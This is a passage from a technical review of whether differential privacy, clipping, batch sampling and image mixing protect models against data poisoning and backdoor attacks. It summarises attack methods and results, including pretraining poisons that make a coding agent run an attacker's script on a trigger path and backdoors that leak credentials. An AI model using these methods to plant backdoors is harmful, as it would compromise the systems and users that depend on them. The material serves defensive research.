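The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.1 to 0.3, and a private model's loss from 1.0 to 1.05. The private model's loss rises by only a quarter as much, so privacy seems to help. But V is (1.05 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 4.75, which makes the private model much worse for that target. V would be 4.5 even if the private model were trained without poisons.

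Oprea and Jagielski tested logistic regression with objective perturbation, the older method that adds noise once to the loss function. They chose this method because it becomes ordinary training as ε grows. The attacker replaced five training images with mislabelled copies of the target. In a separate experiment, they trained with SGD and per-example clipping but no noise. The table gives their results for distinguishing the digits 3 and 5.

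| Training method | Test accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 |

More privacy made the model more vulnerable by this measure. The study also measured "friendly fire", the chance that a defence noticeably raises the loss on a point even without an attack. At ε = 1, the median chance that the loss would rise by more than 0.1 was 28%. With clipping alone, the median chance that it would rise by even 0.01 was at most 3%. The points that poisons damaged most were also the ones that private models most often got wrong.

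The values of V are large because the noise itself harms the private models, while five mislabelled images barely change an ordinary MNIST model, which makes the denominator small. They don't show that poisons had more effect on the private models. Oprea and Jagielski respond that a wrong prediction is equally wrong whether privacy or poisoning caused it. That is a fair reason not to adopt objective perturbation as a defence, but it is less relevant to a hospital that must train privately anyway and wants to know how much harm poisons could add.

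Their evidence that clipping helps is weak. Clipping reduced vulnerability for only 9 of 20 targets (45%) at C = 0.1, 12 (60%) at C = 0.2 and 10 (50%) at C = 0.4, about what one would expect by chance. The experiments also tested noise in one algorithm and clipping in another, so they can't show which of the two accounts for the protection from DP-SGD. The audits by Jagielski and colleagues provide some support for clipping, since the clipping norm mattered more than the noise when the starting weights were random.

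Later papers summarise this early work in opposite ways. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) cites research from 2020 for the view that noise is the main source of DP-SGD's robustness to poisoning. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences interact, cites an analysis that attributes the robustness to clipping alone. Neither view follows from the experiments described so far, because none varied the noise over a useful range while holding C and the model's accuracy fixed.

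### Backdoors in small image networks

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) gives the clearest result for clipping alone. Du, Jia and Song inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST digits and labelled each as the next digit up. They trained a small convolutional network without clipping or noise, with clipping alone at C = 1, and with both clipping and noise. The table gives the attack success rate for three proportions of poisoned examples.

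| Training method | 0.5% poisons | 1% poisons | 5% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.85% | 97.12% | 98.10% |
| Clipping only | 0.23% | 0.35% | 0.30% |
| Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.39% |

Clipping alone defeated 3,000 poisons and lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. That left nothing for noise to improve, so the experiment can't show whether noise would help against a backdoor that survives clipping.

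This backdoor may also have been easy to block, because the false label depends on the digit, so a poisoned 3 and a poisoned 7 push the model in different directions. The attack that defeated clipping in Hong and colleagues' experiments used thousands of poisons that all pushed the model in the same direction.

Noise did matter in another of Du and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct digits, mixed letters into the training data, and then tried to detect the letters by their high loss. This works only if the network hasn't also learned to reconstruct letters. With 10% letters, the detection score (out of 100) was 72.2 after ordinary training, 77.8 with clipping, and 97.1 with clipping and noise at σ = 10. Clipping kept the network from learning such a large minority of the data only when combined with strong noise. A large set of similar poisons might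 present the same problem, although the letters weren't designed as an attack.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) used a simpler backdoor in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, where every poisoned example comes from one class and gets the same false label. In their main tests, they fine-tuned the last layers of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 after adding a patch to 2,500 images, half of one class. Ordinary training gave 91.2% accuracy and an attack success rate of 98.1%.

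With C fixed at 1.2, more noise lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy. With σ fixed at 5.6, raising C could raise or lower the success rate, depending on the optimiser and the learning rate. At a low learning rate, the attack did unexpectedly well when C was small. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such slow, noisy training learns little about ordinary images but still picks up a pattern that repeats in thousands of them. If so, a smaller C can favour a backdoor over everything else the model has to learn. No run used clipping alone, so the effect of noise at a given accuracy remains unclear.

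With 500 poisons instead of 2,500, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%, with an accuracy of 88.7%. Group privacy gives no useful guarantee for 500 poisons at ε = 2, so something else must explain the protection. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by less than three points, whereas in *Witches' Brew* (2020), pushing the success of a targeted attack below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. The attacks differ, but fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the gap, because a pretrained model has far less to learn from noisy gradients. The 2020 result is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost when fine-tuning today.

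Razmi and colleagues also tested three methods that don't clip gradients. One of these, PATE, trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, and then has them vote on labels for a "student" model. Adding noise to the votes makes PATE private, but it resisted backdoors best without noise, when the student learned only from images on which enough teachers agreed. This fits Oprea and Jagielski's argument, since the protection came from voting and PATE without noise has no privacy guarantee.

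The other two methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST, add noise only to the training labels. With 500 poisons, ALIBI also kept attack success at or below 1% at ε = 2, and its accuracy of 89.5% was slightly higher than DP-SGD's. LP-2ST needed an ε of 0.9 to do the same, and its accuracy was only 79.9%. Both methods limited the attack without clipping, but the noise may not be the only reason. They also use a model's own predictions to set the noisy labels, which may correct some of the attacker's false labels.

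### Mixing images

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, can weaken poisons without directly modifying the gradients. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) studied augmentations that combine several images. Mixup averages whole images and their labels, so a poison in a four-way mix supplies only a quarter of the picture and the label. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another, which often covers or removes a backdoor's trigger.

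CutMix worked well against an attack that used a small patch on CIFAR-10 images. With the patch on 10% of one class, CutMix reduced attack success from 45.6% to 7.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.1%. With the patch on the whole class, attack success fell from 98.3% to 14.1%. Mixup helped when 10% of the class was patched but not when the whole class was, and the attack then still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

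Against the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, with 500 poisons, the results depended heavily on whether the attacker had prepared for the defence.

| Augmentation | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 73% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% |

MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image, here by blacking out random patches, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each figure averages 20 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points could be chance, but the jump from 5% to 55% for four-way mixup is too large to be. Testing only against an unprepared attacker would have made four-way mixup look nearly perfect.

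Borgnia and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 86% of the time under DP-SGD, compared with 5% under four-way mixup. However, their "DP-SGD" clipped the average gradient of each batch, because their network used batch normalisation, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. *Witches' Brew* used the same kind of clipping. Clipping the average doesn't limit a poisoned example's share of the update, so neither paper shows how well per-example clipping would have worked.

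They also prove that mixing has a privacy benefit. If the trainer averages m images and adds Laplace noise (a bell-like distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian) of scale s, then releasing T such mixtures satisfies pure ε-privacy with

ε ≤ T/(m·s).

Mixing m images gives a guarantee at least m times as strong as the same noise without mixing. In experiments, adding the noise improved the defence further. With s = 16/255, MaxUp stopped the prepared attacker completely.

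The theorem doesn't explain that success. For 50,000 four-way mixtures with s = 16/255, the more exact formula in the proof gives an ε of about 210, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Even that figure is too low, because the proof assumes that the pixel differences between two images add up to at most 1, and two CIFAR-10 images can differ by far more. Diluting the poisons and disrupting their patterns is a more plausible explanation than privacy.

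### A more decisive experiment

To find out whether clipping or noise reduces the effect of poisoning, an experimenter needs at least four versions of the same training run: ordinary, clipping only, noise only, and both. None of the DP-SGD experiments above includes the noise-only version. That version has no privacy guarantee, and σ has no meaning without C, so its noise should have the same standard deviation as in the run with both. A fifth version, with no clipping but a lower learning rate, would show how much of clipping's benefit comes from slower training.

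*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design, though it measures whether language models repeat planted text and doesn't test poisoning attacks. It compares ordinary training, clipping only and DP-SGD under matched conditions. Clipping alone cut successful extractions from 831 to 364 out of 2,400 on one model but raised them from 175 to 218 on another. With noise at ε = 5, no extractions succeeded on any of the four models. A similar comparison for backdoors on image models might also show that clipping's effect varies while noise works more consistently.

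Experiments also need to vary the number of poisons, k, from one to thousands, because a test at a single value could suggest either that a defense works or that it fails. In Hong and colleagues' tests, clipping alone stopped most single poisons but almost no groups of poisons. In an *Amulet* experiment, private training protected against small numbers of poisons, but with 3,367 poisons the attack succeeded 98.6% and 97.3% of the time in two private settings, as often as against an undefended model.

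Experiments should assume an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises the poisons against it, drawing fresh noise during the search as Ma and colleagues did. Nearly all the attacks on clipped training in this section were designed for ordinary training, and the mixup results show how misleading tests with such attacks can be.

Experiments should compare models with equal clean accuracy, because strong noise can stop almost any attack by stopping the model from learning, as it did on Purchase-100. Experimenters can tune each version to lose, say, two points of accuracy and then compare attack success. Alternatively, they can compare accuracy once every defence has reduced attack success to 1%, as Razmi and colleagues did. They also need many more targets than the 20 common in 2021, since it takes about 200 to distinguish a defence that helps 60% of the time from one that helps 50%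 of the time.

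## How batch size and batch sampling change an attack

Clipping and noise act on one batch at a time, so an attack's outcome also depends on how often the poisons enter a batch. The trainer controls this through the batch size, the number of steps and the sampling method.

### The attacker's pull

Suppose k poisons all have gradients of length C in one fixed direction. At sampling rate q, a batch contains kq of them on average, so over T steps their total push is kqTC. Dividing this by σC√T, the standard deviation of the total noise in that direction, gives a simple measure of the attacker's pull:

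pull = kqTC / (σC√T) = kq√T/σ.

With 60,000 training examples, batches of 600, 10 epochs and a noise multiplier σ of 2, the sampling rate q is 0.01 and the number of steps T is 1,000. One poison then has a pull of 0.16. Twenty poisons have a pull of 3.2, so they move the model about three standard deviations of the noise in their chosen direction.

The clipping norm cancels out of the formula, and so does a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the pull is about 13% lower, because noise averages out less well when steps have unequal weight.

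The formula assumes that the poisons' gradients never shrink or change direction, and that later training neither amplifies nor undoes an early push. It also ignores the randomness of sampling, which matters little here. Twenty poisons enter batches about 200 times in total, so their push averages 200C with a standard deviation of 14C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 63C. Sampling adds substantially to the randomness only when kq, the average number of poisons in a batch, is comparable to σ² or larger.

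For a single poison, the pull is close to the Gaussian privacy parameter μ unless the noise is weak. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, when σ/q is large, a step with random sampling behaves like one in which the poison is always present and the noise multiplier is σ/q. Over T steps, that gives μ = q√T/σ. In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, Van Dijk and Ertan (2026) derive a more exact limit for long training runs, in which √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) replaces 1/σ. At σ = 2 this raises μ only from 0.158 to 0.169, but at σ = 0.5 it makes μ almost four times the pull. μ can exceed the pull because it measures how well someone observing every step could detect the poison, and that observer can give extra weight to steps with unusually large outputs. When the noise is weak, a poison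 is therefore easier to detect than its pull suggests, but it doesn't move the model more than its pull suggests.

By the kμ rule, the 20 poisons in the example could raise the probability of a mistake from 1% to at most about 85%. Real poisons usually have far less effect than the rule allows. At ε = 2, μ is about 0.5, so kμ was about 250 for the 500 backdoor images that Razmi and colleagues added, yet the attack almost never worked.

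### Larger and smaller batches

Training for E epochs takes E/q steps, so the pull can also be written as k√(qE)/σ, which grows with the square root of the batch size. Raising the batch size from 600 to 2,400 at the same σ cuts the steps from 1,000 to 250 and doubles the pull of each poison to 0.32. The pull increases because each poison still enters about ten batches, while the trainer adds noise a quarter as often.

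Larger batches reduce the effect of noise on clean and poisoned examples alike, so they don't increase the poisons' share of the total push. They also weaken privacy, raising ε from about 0.6 to about 1.3 at δ = 0.00001 by the Gaussian approximation. To keep ε at 0.6, a trainer must raise σ from 2 to about 3.8, which removes nearly all of the attacker's gain.

| Batch size | Steps | Pull of 20 poisons at σ = 2 | σ that keeps ε at 0.6 | Pull of 20 poisons at that σ |
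|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 2,400 | 250 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 3.4 |

At a fixed ε, a 400-fold increase in batch size raises the pull by only about a fifth. Comparing batch sizes at a fixed σ might show a large effect on poisoning, but much of it would come from the change in ε.

Without noise, larger batches can weaken an attack. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that write short descriptions of code. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. According to the paper, a poisoned example alone determines the update in a batch of one, but clean examples dilute its effect in larger batches.

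Slower training may explain part of the drop. The trainer divides each gradient by the batch size, so unless the learning rate rises to compensate, an example in a batch of 32 moves the weights 1/32 as far as it would alone. PLBART also wrote much worse summaries at that batch size. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell to 2.7, while two other models stayed above 17.

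### Three ways to draw a batch

DP-SGD's independent draws, described earlier, are called Poisson sampling and produce batches of varying size. In the running example, the batches average 600 examples with a standard deviation of 24. A trainer can instead draw a random set of exactly 600 examples at every step, or shuffle the whole dataset once per epoch and cut it into consecutive batches of 600.

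All three sampling methods include a poisoned example the same number of times on average, so its average influence is the same. Over ten epochs, each poisoned example appears exactly ten times under shuffling and typically 7 to 13 times under Poisson sampling.

The sampling methods differ mainly in how easy they are to analyse. Under Poisson sampling, whether a poisoned example appears in a batch does not depend on the other examples or the other batches, so researchers can analyse each step separately and then combine the steps. In a batch of fixed size, a poisoned example takes the place of another example. Shuffling links the steps, since a poisoned example in the first batch can't appear again until the next epoch.

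Much code nevertheless shuffles the data. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains that picking random examples is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, and that deep learning software handles batches of varying size poorly. Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many developers have since shuffled their data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) says that no one was known to have used Poisson sampling to train with DP-SGD on a massive dataset.

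When batch sizes vary, the trainer must also choose whether to divide the noisy gradient sum by the actual or the expected batch size. Wang and colleagues found that Opacus, Meta's library for private training, divided by the actual size in version 0.13.0, by the expected size from 0.14.0 to the 1.4 releases, and by the expected size rounded down in the 1.5 releases. Dividing by the actual size gives a poisoned example more weight in an unusually small batch, but it also increases the noise in that batch by the same factor.

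### Audits of shuffled training

Chua and colleagues calculated how much the sampling method can change ε in the worst case, for one epoch of 10,000 steps with δ = 0.000001. At σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, which is almost the same as without shuffling. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

In the worst case, every other example contributes −C to its batch's sum and the poison contributes +C. A batch of B examples then sums to −BC without the poison and −(B − 2)C with it. Even if the poison's gradient were zero, its batch would sum to −(B − 1)C, because it would contain one fewer of the other examples. The poisoned batch's sum therefore differs from the others in both cases, which helps an observer find that batch. Once the observer has found it, the random order no longer hides the poison. Enough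 noise makes the batch hard to find.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited this worst case in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, using the settings of published private models. They found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of the 101 combinations of noise, steps and epochs they tested from two papers. The table shows three combinations.

| Dataset | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | ε for Poisson sampling | Measured ε with shuffling |
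|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

They also audited small networks trained on real data. On Fashion-MNIST, with a Poisson ε of 1, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The attacker in these tests planted the poison's gradient in one batch and an opposing gradient in each of the other batches, to make the poison's batch stand out. When the attacker could plant only the poison's gradient, the measured ε was below the Poisson value in every setting.

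An ordinary poisoner is closer to the weaker of these attackers, and can't guarantee that every batch contains a poisoned example because the trainer shuffles the data. The audits are good evidence that a reported ε can be wrong, which would invalidate any certificate calculated from it, but they don't show that shuffling makes poisoning easier. In a test with access only to the finished model, Modi and colleagues added a blank image to MNIST and found that their filter for unusual examples lowered the measured ε under both sampling methods.

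Van Dijk and Ertan analyse random allocation, in which every example goes independently into one randomly chosen batch per epoch. Each poisoned example therefore appears exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary. For long runs with a fixed σ, they prove a Gaussian guarantee in which μ depends on the batch size and the number of epochs just as it does under Poisson sampling.

None of these methods can make up for very weak noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) studies the worst case for one epoch of M shuffled batches and finds that a noise level σ below 1/√(2 ln M) can't give meaningful privacy. With 100 batches, this threshold is about 0.33. Similar limits hold for Poisson sampling.

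Some code shuffles only partially. Annamalai and colleagues tested training with a Poisson ε of 0.1. They measured an ε of 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 when the code shuffled only within blocks of 1,000 examples, and 1.00 when it formed the batches first and then shuffled their order. They found this last mistake in about 290 public code files, mostly for non-private training, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first. If the code forms batches before shuffling, an attacker who supplies consecutive records could put many poisons into the same batch.

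### Bunching poisons or spreading them out

Under per-example clipping, grouping poisoned examples into one batch doesn't change their maximum total contribution to the model's updates. Under whole-batch clipping, grouping them should hurt the attacker, since a single poisoned example with a huge gradient can already dominate a step.

The most direct evidence on bunching comes from non-private training of language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied how the poisons were distributed over batches, though their main finding is that success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the data. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, and used poisons to implant a backdoor that made the model switch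 from English to German after a trigger phrase. Poisons made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

When the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch was fixed, the attack needed about the same number of them however often those batches came. Putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total needed but slightly reduced the number of steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Examples in later batches can build on what the model has already learned from earlier ones, but examples in the same batch all act on the same weights.

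This matters little for an attacker who scatters a few poisons over a huge dataset. Even the least poisoned of these batches contained about 100 poisons among 1,024 examples. If 250 poisons were spread at random over Pythia's full 143,000 batches, the chance that no two shared a batch would be about 80%.

The amount of clean data seen beforehand also made little difference in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fed fully poisoned batches to checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, at the same learning rate. In all three cases, the attack had a high success rate after four poisoned batches.

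The order of the training examples mattered more in fine-tuning. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, worked best when the poisons were spread evenly through the training data. Poisons at the start were mostly ineffective because later training on clean data gradually removed the backdoor. Poisons at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant, but failed when the learning rate fell towards zero.

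In one result that doesn't fit this pattern, twenty poisons could be enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the behaviour harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation. The pull formula can't capture any of these effects, because it gives every appearance of a poison the same weight.

### Attacks that only reorder the data

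An attacker who controls the order of the training data may not need to poison any of it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who has compromised part of the system that delivers the data, such as the storage software. The attacker trains a small model alongside the victim's, uses it to estimate the loss on each example, and delivers the examples in a harmful order, such as highest loss first.

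Two training steps show why order matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ₁, and let H₂ be the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. After both steps, the weights are approximately

θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but changes the last term to η²H₁g₂. The attacker looks for a batch order in which many such small terms add up to harm the model.

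On CIFAR-10, changing only the order of the batches reduced test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the examples into different batches reduced it to between 26% and 31%. Even those were the best results of each run, from the first epoch, before the attack had started. Afterwards the models did little better than guessing. On a news classification task, reordering batches had almost no effect, but regrouping examples could lower accuracy from 91% to 57%.

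Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without training the model on any triggered images. The attacker calculates the gradient that triggered images would produce, then searches random sets of clean images for a set whose gradient is similar. With full access to the model and a conspicuous trigger, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with batches of 32, 77% with 64 and 69% with 128, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisons at every batch size. These results are weak evidence that larger batches protect against this attack, because they varied widely between target classes and an attacker without access to the model did best with batches of 128.

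These models, too, were trained without differential privacy. DP-SGD's usual guarantee wouldn't cover the attack, because it depends on the trainer drawing batches at random. Clipping might not help much either, since clean examples don't necessarily have unusually large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers check the source of the randomness used to select their batches.

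## Backdoor experiments on language models

Developers train language models on more text than anyone could check, much of it from the open web. Until recently, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned data an attacker could add as a share of that text, such as 0.1%. If backdoors needed a fixed share, they would become harder to plant as training sets grew.

### How many poisons an unprotected model needs

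Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

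The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

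Backdoors in small classifiers also worked with similar numbers of poisons in datasets of very different sizes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), about 50 poisons, or 4.2% of the training data, made a backdoor reliable. In *Amulet*, 67 poisons, or 0.1%, were enough in a dataset more than 50 times as large.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make it leak a user's credentials. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, and that no backdoor worked with fewer than 750.

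Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent ran the script at least once in 32 tries on 0.6%, 0.8% or 20.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the size of its training set. These were single runs, so they don't establish a threshold, but the failures with 250 documents show that 250 isn't enough for every backdoor.

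Much larger attacks worked. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text with documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a note about a routine software fix. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The largest agent then ran the script on 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. Fake conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% on the 32-try measure.

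These models were trained with gradient clipping at 1.0 during pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. Standard training software clips the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit the poisoned examples' share of the update. Hu and colleagues didn't train models without clipping for comparison, but their results show that a backdoor can survive this kind of clipping at all three stages.

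### Why clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

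Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the German, and training tends to link it to the task. Clean lists contain the same task without the name, which makes the name the better predictor. The effect also appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits. With 500 mislabelled digits that had a white patch, the backdoor worked on 9.8% of test digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The clean data had to resemble the poisons, and the German experiment still required a minimum number of poisons.

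Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different explanation, based on an exact analysis of a single artificial neuron. An attacker who cuts the share of poisoned examples a hundredfold needs a trigger ten times as strong if the neuron can't learn new features, but only about three times as strong if it can. This helps explain why very small shares can work, but it doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned examples will be enough as the dataset grows, because the trigger must still get stronger as the share falls.

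The damage from indiscriminate attacks seems to depend on the share of training text that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on different proportions of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Clean text counteracts corrupted text when both affect the same predictions, but it rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the backdoor.

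### DP-SGD on a three-billion-parameter model

*Amulet* reports a test of DP-SGD against a backdoor in a large language model. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned with LoRA to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set, SST-2, has 67,349 records. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some records and gave those records the target label. The table shows averages over five runs.

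| Poisons | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A model trained without poisoned examples or differential privacy had an accuracy of 95.8%, so differential privacy lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. Private training almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned examples, about halved the success of one with 673, and had almost no effect on one with 3,367.

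Six poisons were unreliable even without a defence. In a second set of five undefended runs, they succeeded on 2.1% of triggered reviews in one run and 33.9% in another. Some of these successes are ordinary errors, since a clean model with 95.8% accuracy would get about 4% of triggered reviews wrong if its mistakes were evenly divided between the two labels. The 2.0% and 3.6% in the second row are therefore no higher than expected without a backdoor.

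### Why DP-SGD did better than its guarantee

*Amulet* connects these results to the minimum of (1/ε)·ln τ poisons that Ma and colleagues proved. The bound permits more damage as the number of poisons grows, but its values are far from the measured ones. Starting from a 4% error rate, it allows three poisons to raise the error to 50% at ε = 1, and a single poison to do so at ε = 8, so it gives no guarantee against 67 poisons.

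The bound also implies that protection should be much weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 1. In the experiment, the two success rates differed by only 4.5 percentage points with 673 poisons, and each had a standard error of more than 4 points. With 3,367 poisons, the attack was slightly more successful at ε = 1, the stronger privacy setting.

The attack may have had similar results at ε = 8 and ε = 1 partly because the two settings used similar amounts of noise. *Amulet* doesn't report the batch size, the number of epochs, σ, C or δ. If training lasted three epochs and δ was 0.00001, Van Dijk and Ertan's approximation gives a σ of about 0.38 for ε = 8 and 0.55 for ε = 1 with batches of 64. With batches of 1,000, it gives about 0.49 and 1.02. An eightfold difference in ε could thus mean only about 1.5 to 2 times as much noise. Still, the extra noise lowered clean accuracy by four to six points without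 making a clear difference to the attack.

Noise alone probably didn't mask the effect of the 67 poisons either. In the same hypothetical settings, 67 poisons whose gradients always had the maximum clipped length and pointed in one direction would move the model by 6 to 29 standard deviations of the noise. The real poisons' gradients must have been less consistent, or the clipped updates were too small to change the model's predictions. Each poison was a different review, so their gradients probably differed in direction.

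This makes clipping or slower learning a more likely cause than noise, but the experiment can't confirm it because it included no run with clipping alone and no ordinary run with a lower learning rate.

Results from a different attack also suggest that the exact ε matters little. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and after a victim fine-tunes it, the backdoor reveals the fine-tuning data. When the victim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD, the highest of five extraction scores fell from 89.9 to 1.0 at ε = 4 and to 3.0 at ε = 100. Here DP-SGD limited what the model memorised from clean data, so the result is weak evidence of how well it blocks poisons.

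Differential privacy may reduce performance more when fine-tuning has to teach the model something new. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor hidden in a model's code. At ε = 4 the attack never succeeded, but the model lost more than half of what it would have gained from fine-tuning. Sentiment classification is easy for a pretrained model, which may be why differential privacy reduced performance so little in *Amulet*.

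*Amulet* attributes the failure against 3,367 poisons to their forming a subpopulation. It treats 67 poisons as outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, but thousands as a group whose gradients share a direction, and limiting each example's influence doesn't limit the group's. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding on images that clipped gradients from many poisons added up. But the 67 poisons followed the same recipe as the 3,367, so their gradients presumably had as much in common. A simpler reading is that the poisons' combined effect grows with their number until it is large enough to change predictions, and that 673 poisons is close to that point.

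The attack was also old and did not account for clipping. An attacker who expected DP-SGD could choose the reviews and the trigger so that the clipped gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, or in a direction where clean examples have little effect. Preparing for the defence could make the attack far more successful, as it did in the mixup experiments on images. A better attack might therefore succeed with 67 poisons, even though this one failed.

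*Amulet* also tested ONION, a defence that uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. ONION kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% for every number of poisons and lowered accuracy by about two points. Against 673 or more poisons, it worked much better than DP-SGD. However, ONION has to recognise the trigger to remove it, which DP-SGD does not, and "cf" is easy to spot. A trigger that belongs in the text, like the file paths that Hu and colleagues used, would be much harder to remove.

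### An earlier study of clipping and noise

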